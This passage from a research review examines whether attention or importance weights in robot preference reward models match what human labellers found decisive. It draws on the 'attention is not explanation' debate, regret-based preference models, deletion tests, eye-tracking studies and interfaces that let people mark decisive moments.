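| **Score** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In model A the lift has four times the weight of the grasp but half the reward, so a policy trained on the rewards alone would favour grasping. In model B the two steps have equal weights, and the policy would favour lifting. If both models also give the rival clip the same score, the label cannot distinguish between them. Longer clips leave more room for such differences, because a 100-step clip has 100 rewards and 99 independent weights but only one score.

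A network uses the same parameters for every clip, which removes some of this freedom. Suppose another clip shows the grasp twice, with the same reward each time. Because the weights add up to 1, this clip scores 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B, whatever the individual weights are. The probability that it is preferred to the original clip is 0.60 under model A and 0.40 under model B, so enough labels on that pair would distinguish the models.

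This works only if the data contain such pairs and a step has the same reward in every clip. A Markovian reward model guarantees that the reward stays the same. The Preference Transformer can give the second grasp a different reward because different steps came before it, so the model needs more data to reach the same certainty. No amount of data can determine the overall level of the rewards.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from the fact that comparisons do not determine a unique reward for each step, and it penalises rewards that are large or change quickly over time. The penalty narrows the set of possible rewards, but the preference for smooth rewards comes from the designers. If a person judged the clip by a collision lasting two frames, a smooth reward would spread the collision's effect over neighbouring frames.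 Gao, Shi and colleagues consider the Preference Transformer's weights hard to interpret because they are trained only on labels for whole clips. Their method fixes the weights in advance, which prevents the trade-off but leaves open whether the fixed weights are right.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers debated this question first. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these networks, an LSTM reads the text in both directions, and an attention layer then weights the words. Papers often presented such weights as the reasons for a prediction. In one negative film review, for instance, the word "waste" had a large weight.

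Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, the attention weights correlated at 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with the gradients was only about 0.1. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with the attention weights.

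They then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same prediction, and found some that changed it by no more than 0.01. In the negative review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" with the same result. Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in their hospital records strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

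Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search had too much freedom because it chose new weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and proposed four tests of their own.

1. Make all the weights equal and retrain. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
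2. Retrain from different random starting points. The weights stayed similar for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes.
3. Give the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and see whether they help.
4. Train a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions with attention as different as possible.

The fourth test uses the loss

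$$L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, $\alpha$ stands for their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. Such models existed for all four remaining datasets. Their F1 scores matched the originals, and their attention was between 0.41 and 0.51 away from the original on a scale that ends at 0.69. Shared parameters therefore reduce the freedom without removing it. For a similar change in predictions, choosing weights text by text had allowed much larger differences.

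In the third test, the original weights gave different results from the substitutes on three of the four datasets. The table gives the simple network's F1 score with each set of weights.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
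| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had not produced them, so they contain information about which words matter. The substitutes did worse than equal weights on both film datasets but better on the two sets of medical records, and for anaemia they matched the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether the weights count as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to how the model reached its output or only plausible to a reader.

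Later work has not settled the question in general. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods, such as gradients, to find out which inputs mattered, because they were designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expects the dispute to continue for some time. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures. They concluded from experiments with people that attention still did not work as an explanation that increases trust in the model.

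*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested the heatmaps of models that combine medical images with language. The tests measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the marked region, how well they agreed with radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the model's output. Every such model failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Heatmaps can therefore be trustworthy in one model and misleading in another, so each model needs to be tested.

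### What carries over to preference models

Jain and Wallace found much better agreement when the network processed each word separately before the attention layer. On long film reviews, the correlation with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect that a recurrent network mixes information from all the words, so that the weight shown for one word applies to a mixture of them. The Preference Transformer has the same arrangement as the recurrent network, with a causal transformer in place of the LSTM. Search-Based Preference Weighting is closer to the network that processes words separately, because each weight multiplies a reward computed from that step alone.

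Preference prediction also reduces a long sequence to a single number, which Wiegreffe and Pinter identify as a source of flexibility in how text classifiers assign attention. This flexibility has more serious consequences for a robot because two preference models with the same predictions can train policies that behave differently, whereas text classifiers with the same predictions are equally useful even if their attention differs.

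Their tests would need little adaptation. Verma and Metcalf's control with even weights resembles the first test, and Hindsight PRIOR passed it. For the Preference Transformer, a researcher could retrain the model from several random starting points and measure how often the weights peak at the same steps. The learned weights could also replace the distance-based weights in Search-Based Preference Weighting. If an ordinary Markovian reward model predicted new human labels better with them than with equal or shuffled weights, the learned weights would contain information about the steps themselves.

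### Recovering rewards when the answer is known

A direct test needs tasks in which the researcher knows the right answer for every step. Multiple instance learning provides many such tasks. A model learns from labels on whole collections, called bags, and must identify which items, or instances, were responsible for each label. For example, a pathologist may label a tissue slide as cancerous without marking the cancerous cells. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed using attention weights to find the key instances.

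Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish between which instances matter and which outcome each one supports. Attention weights can show only which instances matter, because they are never negative and are the same for every outcome. Likewise, a preference model's weights can show which states matter but not which preference each state supports.

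*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attention weights identify the evidence for and against a prediction. In one test, each bag of handwritten digits is labelled according to whether it contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard attention model scored 99.1 out of 100 at classifying the bags, but its attention weights were poor at identifying opposing evidence. They scored 86.8 at picking out the digits that support the label, and the average fell to 53.1 when the test also covered digits that count against it. The researchers then added a second set of attention weights, trained to stay close to the first while producing a different prediction. This raised the average to 89.7 and left the score for supporting digits at 86.8.

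Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied the same idea to reward learning, treating a trajectory as the bag and its steps as the instances. They designed five tasks in which the reward depends on something missing from the recorded state. Four are navigation tasks in which the state contains only the agent's position.

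- **Timer:** a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone slides left and right.
- **Key:** the treasure pays nothing until the agent has picked up a key.
- **Charger:** the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- **Lunar Lander:** a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

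A program labelled each trajectory with its true total reward, and four models learned from these totals. The first had no memory. The second was an LSTM that predicted the total from its final hidden state. As in RUDDER, the reward of a step was the change in the prediction at that step. The third was an LSTM that output a reward at every step and added them up. The fourth also passed the current state and action directly to the part that outputs the reward, so the LSTM needed to remember only the past.

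The table shows the mean squared errors in the Key task and in Dial, a simpler problem. In Dial, each step turns a hidden dial, and the reward is the dial's position times a displayed value.

| | Key, total | Key, per step | Dial, total | Dial, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, total only | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| LSTM, reward at every step | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
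| LSTM with direct connection | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

The best models recovered the hidden rewards closely. But in the Key task, the LSTM trained only on totals predicted those totals best and was hardly better than the memoryless network at predicting rewards for individual steps. Its error per step varied a lot between the ten runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Dial, too, the model that best predicted the totals was not the best at predicting the step rewards. Accuracy on whole clips is therefore a poor substitute for checking individual steps, but with human preferences it is usually the only check available.

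The researchers also constructed trajectories to test what information the LSTM stored. In the Charger task, its internal state tracked the charge level as the agent moved in and out of the charging zone. The strongest model was also robust to labelling errors. In almost every comparison, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it performed as badly as the memoryless model did with correct labels.

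These results are encouraging about recovering hidden rewards in principle, but a total is much more informative than a preference because it fixes the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. The study involved no people, and its models added up rewards without importance weights, so it didn't test whether weights can be recovered. Kim and colleagues took their LSTM baseline from this work and trained it on preferences instead of totals.

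### Judging a clip by its mistakes

Importance weights assume that a person adds up rewards but counts some steps more than others. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by how far it departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure regret:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\mathrm{regret}(A)-\mathrm{regret}(B)}}$$

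$V^*(s_t)$ is the total future reward from state $s_t$ if the robot acts optimally, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total if it first takes action $a_t$ and acts optimally from then on. An optimal action has zero regret, even if chance leads to a bad outcome afterward.

In the grid world from their study, the step at fault can depend on whether steps are judged by regret or by summed reward. A delivery van gets a reward of 50 at its destination, −1 for each move on plain road, and −3 for crossing a brick cell with a roadblock. If the best route crosses the roadblock and then one plain cell, the best total from the start is $-3-1+50=46$. In clip A, the van turns the wrong way, comes back and crosses the roadblock.

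| | Reward | Best total before the move | Best total after the move | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | −1 | 46 | 45 | 2 |
| Return | −1 | 45 | 46 | 0 |
| Roadblock | −3 | 46 | 49 | 0 |
| **Clip A** | −5 | | | 2 |

The roadblock is the worst moment in terms of reward, but in terms of regret it was the right move and the wrong turn was the only mistake. The two measures can also favour different clips. If the van in clip B makes the wrong turn, comes back and makes it again, clip B has a return of −3 and a regret of 4. The summed-reward model then gives clip B a 0.88 probability of being preferred, while the regret model gives clip A the same probability.

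To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of the delivery game, expressed the rewards in dollars and let them drive the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had not understood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 0.57 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.54 for the summed-reward model. The regret model describes people better, but much of what they chose remains unexplained.

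The clearest evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position than it started from, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. When the researchers split the data into sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With sets of about 180 or more, rewards learned with either model always did.

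Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited labels generated by regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, while labels generated by summed reward may not be. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either $r$ or −10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the higher total will rank $r$ above 0 and 0 above −10, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. The labels are therefore the same in both cases, even though the risky action is the better choice only when $r$ is above 10.

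Importance weights are hard to read as reasons because a person who judges by regret can look like someone who adds up rewards with unequal weights. A weighted-sum model could fit the label on clips A and B by giving the wrong turn a large weight, which would then reflect that the turn was a mistake, not that the person paid it extra attention. But regret does not explain every peak in the weights. The ant's flip in the Preference Transformer's failed clip would have high regret, but the correct turn towards the goal in the successful clip would have none.

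One weakness of the model is that it assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for a complicated robot. Another is that a program has to estimate $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for a reward it is still learning. The model has nevertheless changed how some researchers build scripted teachers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories because labelling short segments by summed reward does not match human judgements. Regret and summed reward rank two trajectories the same way when both start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Most tests of importance weights, however, use scripted teachers that label short segments by summed reward.

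### Deleting the steps with large weights

A deletion test checks whether the weights predict which steps would change the preference model's label. The researcher removes or replaces the steps with the largest weights and runs the model again. If the weights are a good guide, the label should flip sooner than if the steps were chosen at random. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the version for medical images, in which a program removes patches from the most to the least important and records how fast the model's confidence falls. The reverse test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first.

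For a weighted average of rewards, a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. If the remaining weights keep their proportions, deleting step $t$ changes the score by

$$\Delta\hat G=\frac{w_t\,(\hat G-\hat r_t)}{1-w_t}$$

A step therefore has little effect when its reward is close to the clip's score, however large its weight. The clip used earlier to explain the Preference Transformer consisted of an approach, a grasp and a lift, and its score was 0.9. The last column of the table shows the result of recalculating the attention among the remaining steps, as the Preference Transformer would, with the rewards held fixed.

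| Deleted step | Weight | Reward | Score, proportions kept | Score, attention recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.3 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| Grasp | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Lift | 0.1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

If the rival clip scores 0.7, deleting the lift flips the predicted label but deleting the grasp does not, even though the grasp has six times the lift's weight. Predicting the effect of a deletion therefore requires the rewards as well as the weights.

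Early, Evers and Ramchurn point out that removing a key instance may change nothing if another one provides the same evidence. A lift lasts for many frames, so deleting one frame would make the lift look unimportant. The researchers also tried showing the model one instance at a time, which avoids this problem but misses effects that depend on several instances together. Their most thorough method removes many subsets of instances and fits a linear model to the results. Their methods identified the important instances up to 30% more accurately than existing methods.

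The edit itself can also distort the result. Removing one image from a bag of images leaves a valid bag, but removing the grasp from a clip makes the cup appear to jump into the gripper, which the model never saw in training. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) measured such effects in models that predict a sequence of choices from past choices and rewards. In a transformer, replacing the past rewards with rewards from other sequences had an effect of 0.094 per choice, compared with 0.220 for deleting them. Deletion had an effect of 0.257 even in a setting where past rewards should have contributed nothing. In a recurrent network, the two edits gave similar results (0.502 and 0.470). A deletion test on robot clips should therefore use more than one kind of edit.

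Deletion tests of importance weights in robot preference models are hard to find. Kim and colleagues support their interpretation with plots and videos. Related tests exist for reward models without such weights. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used gradients, covered parts of the input and constructed artificial inputs by hand. In a grid world, the learned reward depended mainly on the image after a move and hardly on the one before it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses alternative trajectories to explain trained reward models of any type.

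Reward models for language have had more direct tests. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed parts of the input from models that score solutions to problems. A person marking a solution would want to know the question, but deleting the question generally changed the models' scores less than deleting parts of the solution. The scores therefore depended largely on whether the solution was internally consistent.

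*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used gradients to find the words that most influenced a score, then paraphrased them without changing the meaning until the model's predicted preference flipped. Those words controlled the prediction, but a person who cared about the meaning would have had no reason to change their mind. A robot's reward model could similarly respond to a change in joint angle too small for anyone watching to notice.

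A researcher could also test the weights on the person by changing the high-weight step in the simulator, letting the physics run on from there, and showing the same person the new clip. Changing a low-weight step by a similar amount would serve as a control. If the person's choice flipped mainly after the high-weight changes, the weights would predict both human judgements and the model's. Even then, the person may care about a changed grasp only because the cup later falls.

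## Comparing inferred importance with where people look and what they say

Verma and Metcalf plan to compare the states their world model attends to with the states people focus on when they compare clips. No study appears to have made that comparison yet for Hindsight PRIOR or any other method that weights the steps of a robot clip. Kim and colleagues call the Preference Transformer's weights "well-aligned with human intent", but they relied on their own reading of plots and videos, as did Zhao and colleagues.

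A proper comparison would need a record of what the labellers noticed or considered decisive in the same clips to which the model assigns weights. Researchers have collected such records in related settings, and these give some idea of what the comparison might find.

### What people name when they compare robot clips

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, after each had compared 36 pairs of clips. In every clip, a simulated arm picked up one of six cans and placed it in a bin. The participants watched a recording of their own screen and recalled what they had been thinking, then answered questions about their criteria. Every participant put either safety or efficiency first.

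| Criterion | Features that people considered |
|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, distances, contact force |
| Efficiency | Speed, path length, time, power use |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed and path, orientation of the gripper, position of the grasp |

Some of these features, such as path length and smoothness, build up over the whole clip, whereas a collision happens in particular frames. Lyu and colleagues built an interface that lets people jump to important frames, but they defined such frames for only three of the eleven features: collisions, distances and times. If someone prefers a clip because the arm took a shorter path, fairly even weights over the clip would describe that judgement best, and a sharp peak would be misleading.

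People also overlook things. One participant did not notice a can lightly hitting the table, so the collision cannot have influenced the label, even though a world model might give it a large weight and the participant might well have cared about it had they noticed.

Importance can even change within a session. Another participant first thought the robot must not knock the can over, because it would probably fail to pick it up afterwards. After seeing the robot push a can over and grab it anyway, he changed the priority he gave to collisions. A method that gives the same event the same weight throughout would be wrong about him either before or after that clip.

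### How far people agree on what draws their eyes

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the gaze of 12 people watching two robots at once. Each person watched eight minutes of video from a living room, a kitchen or a search for a missing person in a hallway, with three camera views per robot. The researchers calculated an attraction score for each robot activity by dividing the activity's share of all gaze shifts from one robot to the other by its share of the time. An activity that takes up 10% of the time and attracts 20% of the shifts scores 2.

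Fine movements of the gripper and arm, and actions with a clear goal, scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. This gives some support to the idea behind Hindsight PRIOR, since handling an object also tends to affect what happens next.

However, the ranking of activities differed from person to person. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when everyone's ranking is identical. Its value for random rankings depends on the size of the group, averaging 0.25 for four people and 0.08 for twelve. To compare groups of different sizes, $W$ can be converted to the average rank correlation between two people, where $m$ is the number of people:

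$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

| | Kendall's $W$ | Average correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, all 12 people | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Actions, four people in the same scenario | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Motions, all 12 people | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Motions, hallway | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Motions, kitchen | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Motions, living room | 0.18 | −0.09 |

Actions include opening, grabbing and carrying, while motions are lower-level movements such as turning the wrist. People who watched the same scenario agreed moderately about which actions they looked at. In the living room, they agreed about motions no better than chance.

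Differences between people limit how well any shared set of weights can match each person's priorities. If two people's rankings correlate at 0.39 to 0.60, even an ideal shared ranking would correlate with one person's at only about 0.62 to 0.77, roughly the square root of those figures. Hindsight PRIOR gives a clip the same weights whoever labels it, so it would face this limit if people who compare robot clips differ as much. Verma and Metcalf mention personalisation as future work.

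The disagreement may be smaller than these figures suggest. Each participant saw a different combination of videos and talked to the robots while watching, which may have affected where they looked. They were also monitoring the robots, not deciding which one had behaved better.

### What gaze can prove

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they compared still images instead of robot clips. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images, and chose the image they preferred. They looked at both images about evenly until roughly one second before answering, then shifted their gaze towards the image they were about to choose. By the time they answered, about 80% of their looking time was on that image.

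Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13. The last place they looked alone predicted the choice in 76% of trials. The other gaze measurements together predicted it in 68%.

Gaze therefore helps predict which option a person will choose, but it doesn't show why. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not analyse which parts of an image people looked at. When people compare two robot clips, their final gaze shift could even be away from the clip that contains the decisive moment. If the robot drops a cup in clip B, a viewer may decide against B because of the drop and then look at clip A last.

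Looking time is also a poor measure of importance in a video. A slow approach gets more looking time than a quick grasp because it lasts longer. The attraction score in *Attune* corrects for duration, but a shift towards one robot can still mean that the other has become boring. One participant explained a shift by saying "I just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing".

Gaze recorded during a different task is even harder to interpret. Atari-HEAD, for example, contains gaze recordings from people playing Atari games. Players look at what they need to see to choose their next move, whereas people comparing two finished clips look for differences between them. Researchers could therefore use the recordings to test whether a world model's attention resembles a player's, but not whether it resembles that of someone comparing clips.

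Hindsight can distort the reasons people give for where they looked. After the monitoring session in *Attune*, participants replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them. Their explanations were usually plausible, but several participants doubted that these matched what they had been thinking at the time. Knowing how the clip ended made it hard to tell memory from justification, and one participant worried that the tool "makes me fake remember". A person who has just seen a robot drop a cup may also blame the grasp, even if they had noticed nothing wrong with it before the drop. Asking during the clip would reduce this problem, but the interruption could change where people look.

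Gaze may be more useful for judging the quality of a label than for finding the decisive step. In the image study, people switched between the two images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A reward model could be trained with less weight on labels that seem uncertain, even without data on what the person was looking at.

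### Training robots with human gaze

Gaze can improve a robot's performance even if it doesn't explain a preference. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of operators controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual reality headset. They drew a crosshair on each training image where the operator was looking, then trained a robot control model to imitate the operator's actions. A small separate network learned to predict the gaze point from the last three camera frames and the written instruction. Its prediction sets the crosshair's position when the robot works on its own, so the robot doesn't need an eye tracker.

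The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with a method that uses gaze only during training, by adding a loss that pulls the model's internal attention towards where the operator looked. They trained each method on 200 demonstrations per task, and the table shows the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

| | No gaze | Gaze used to train attention | Gaze crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
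| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38 | 60 | 72 |
| Stack cubes in order | 30 | 44 | 52 |
| Clear a table | 16 | 8 | 44 |
| Fold a towel | 42 | 20 | 44 |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18 | 44 | 72 |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| **Mean** | 26.3 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

The crosshair helped in every task, though barely in the towel task. Training the model's attention to match human gaze gave mixed results and halved the success rate in two tasks. Making a model's attention more human-like therefore does not reliably improve its behaviour. Requiring a preference model's importance weights to match a labeller's gaze could be similarly unreliable.

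To test how much the robot relied on the crosshair, Zhou, Yan and colleagues removed it after training in the bowl-stacking task. Success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% without any gaze. Training with gaze seems to have had a lasting benefit, and the crosshair seems to have helped further during the task. The size of this further benefit is uncertain because the drop amounts to only seven attempts out of 50. This training had also used only images with a crosshair, so the unfamiliar images may themselves have lowered the robot's success.

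In the ball-catching task, much of the benefit of gaze seems to come from looking ahead. With a crosshair on the ball's current position, 12% of attempts succeeded, no better than the 14% without a crosshair. Placing the crosshair where a program expected the ball to be about half a second later raised success to 38%, and using predicted human gaze raised it to 52%.

This lead would complicate a comparison between gaze and importance weights. When operators cleared the table, their gaze typically settled near the next object 1.67 seconds, or about 50 video frames, before the gripper closed on it. In a step-by-step comparison, human attention would be on the cup during the approach, while a model's weight might peak at the grasp. The two would appear to disagree even if both reflected the importance of grasping the cup. People who watch a robot may look ahead by a different amount, so a study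 of judges would have to measure their lead separately.

Researchers have also added gaze to reward models for text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used a network to predict how long people would look at each word, and gave these predictions to the reward model along with the text. In one test, accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 65.5% to 71.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring words, because readers also take in text on either side of where they are looking. This method reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the earlier gaze method.

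Neither study recorded the eye movements of the people who gave the preference labels. The predicted gaze is based only on the text, which the reward model already has, so it can't show what a particular labeller noticed. It is a general assumption about which words attract attention, similar to Hindsight PRIOR's assumption about which states attract attention.

### Letting people mark the decisive moment

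A more direct approach is to ask. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, proposes an interface in which a person chooses the better clip and then marks the time steps that mattered to the choice, in either clip. Each step gets a mark $e_t$ of 1 or 0. The program compares the marks with the reward model's sensitivity at each step, meaning how strongly the reward changes when the state and action change slightly:

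$$\xi_t=\sum_{\text{inputs}}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\hat r(s_t+\epsilon_i,a_t+\epsilon_i)\right|$$

The $\epsilon_i$ are small random changes, and averaging over $N$ of them makes the result more stable. An extra loss then encourages high sensitivity at marked steps and low sensitivity elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{mark}}=-\sum_t\big[e_t\log p_t+(1-e_t)\log(1-p_t)\big],\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\xi_t}}$$

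A step with a sensitivity of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if the person marked it and 2.13 if they did not. Another term penalises sensitivity at every step, because people usually mark only a few.

The preference label still has to determine the direction of the reward, because the marks don't show whether a step was good or bad. Sensitivity also differs from the size of the reward. A model could give every frame of a lift the same high reward and have almost no sensitivity there, even if the lift was the reason for the person's choice. The extra loss would then push the model to distinguish slightly different lifts, which may not be what the person meant.

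Karalus added the marks to PEBBLE and tested them on three simulated walking and running robots with 700 comparisons each. The marks could speed up learning, but a program supplied them, so the experiment did not measure how long people would take to make them or how accurate people would be. Karalus asks for marks on whole time steps because choosing among individual sensor readings would take much more mental effort. Karalus also describes an earlier method by Basu and colleagues that asked people which feature had influenced their choice. That method could also improve learning, but it was limited to linear reward models.

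*PREDILECT* (2024) uses people's own words to find the moment they are responding to. The program links a response to a measurable feature and a positive or negative sentiment, then searches the clip for the stretch where that feature is highest or lowest. For example, if a person complains that the robot came too close, the program can mark the stretch with the smallest distance as a negative highlight. Unlike attention weights, highlights show whether the person liked or disliked what happened. But the program can only find moments that its list of features can describe. It could also choose the wrong moment if the person was objecting to an earlier approach that felt more threatening.

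Lyu and colleagues measured the burden on people of using a related interface, in which a program suggests the important moments. The interface adds buttons that replay events such as a collision or the release of the can, and charts that show when a clip is unusual in some respect. It also shows people varied clips early on and tells them whether their answers to repeated pairs are consistent. Twenty-one people used this interface and another 21 used an ordinary one. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

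| | Ordinary interface | Interface with suggested moments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated pairs with the same answer | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Total labelling time, seconds | 1,350 | 1,877 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| "I may overlook some important details", from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The new interface took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12, but people gave more consistent answers. If errors are independent and there are no ties, this consistency implies error rates of about 6% with the new interface and 12% with the other. A robot trained with the new interface would get fewer labels from an hour of work, but with about half the error rate. The differences in mental effort and in concern about missed details were not statistically significant.

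More consistent answers do not necessarily reflect people's own priorities better. If an interface repeatedly offers to replay collisions, people may start to judge by collisions, and do so very consistently. Lyu and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so something other than the replay buttons may have improved consistency. To check importance weights fairly, an interface should ask people which moment decided their choice before it suggests one.

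Such a check would need marks on only a few dozen clips, not on every training pair. Several people could each mark the decisive steps in the same clips, and researchers could count how often the steps with the largest weights were marked. How often people agree with each other would be a realistic upper benchmark. If one person's marks matched another's 60% of the time, a model that reached 50% would be nearly as good a guide to someone's reasons as another person.
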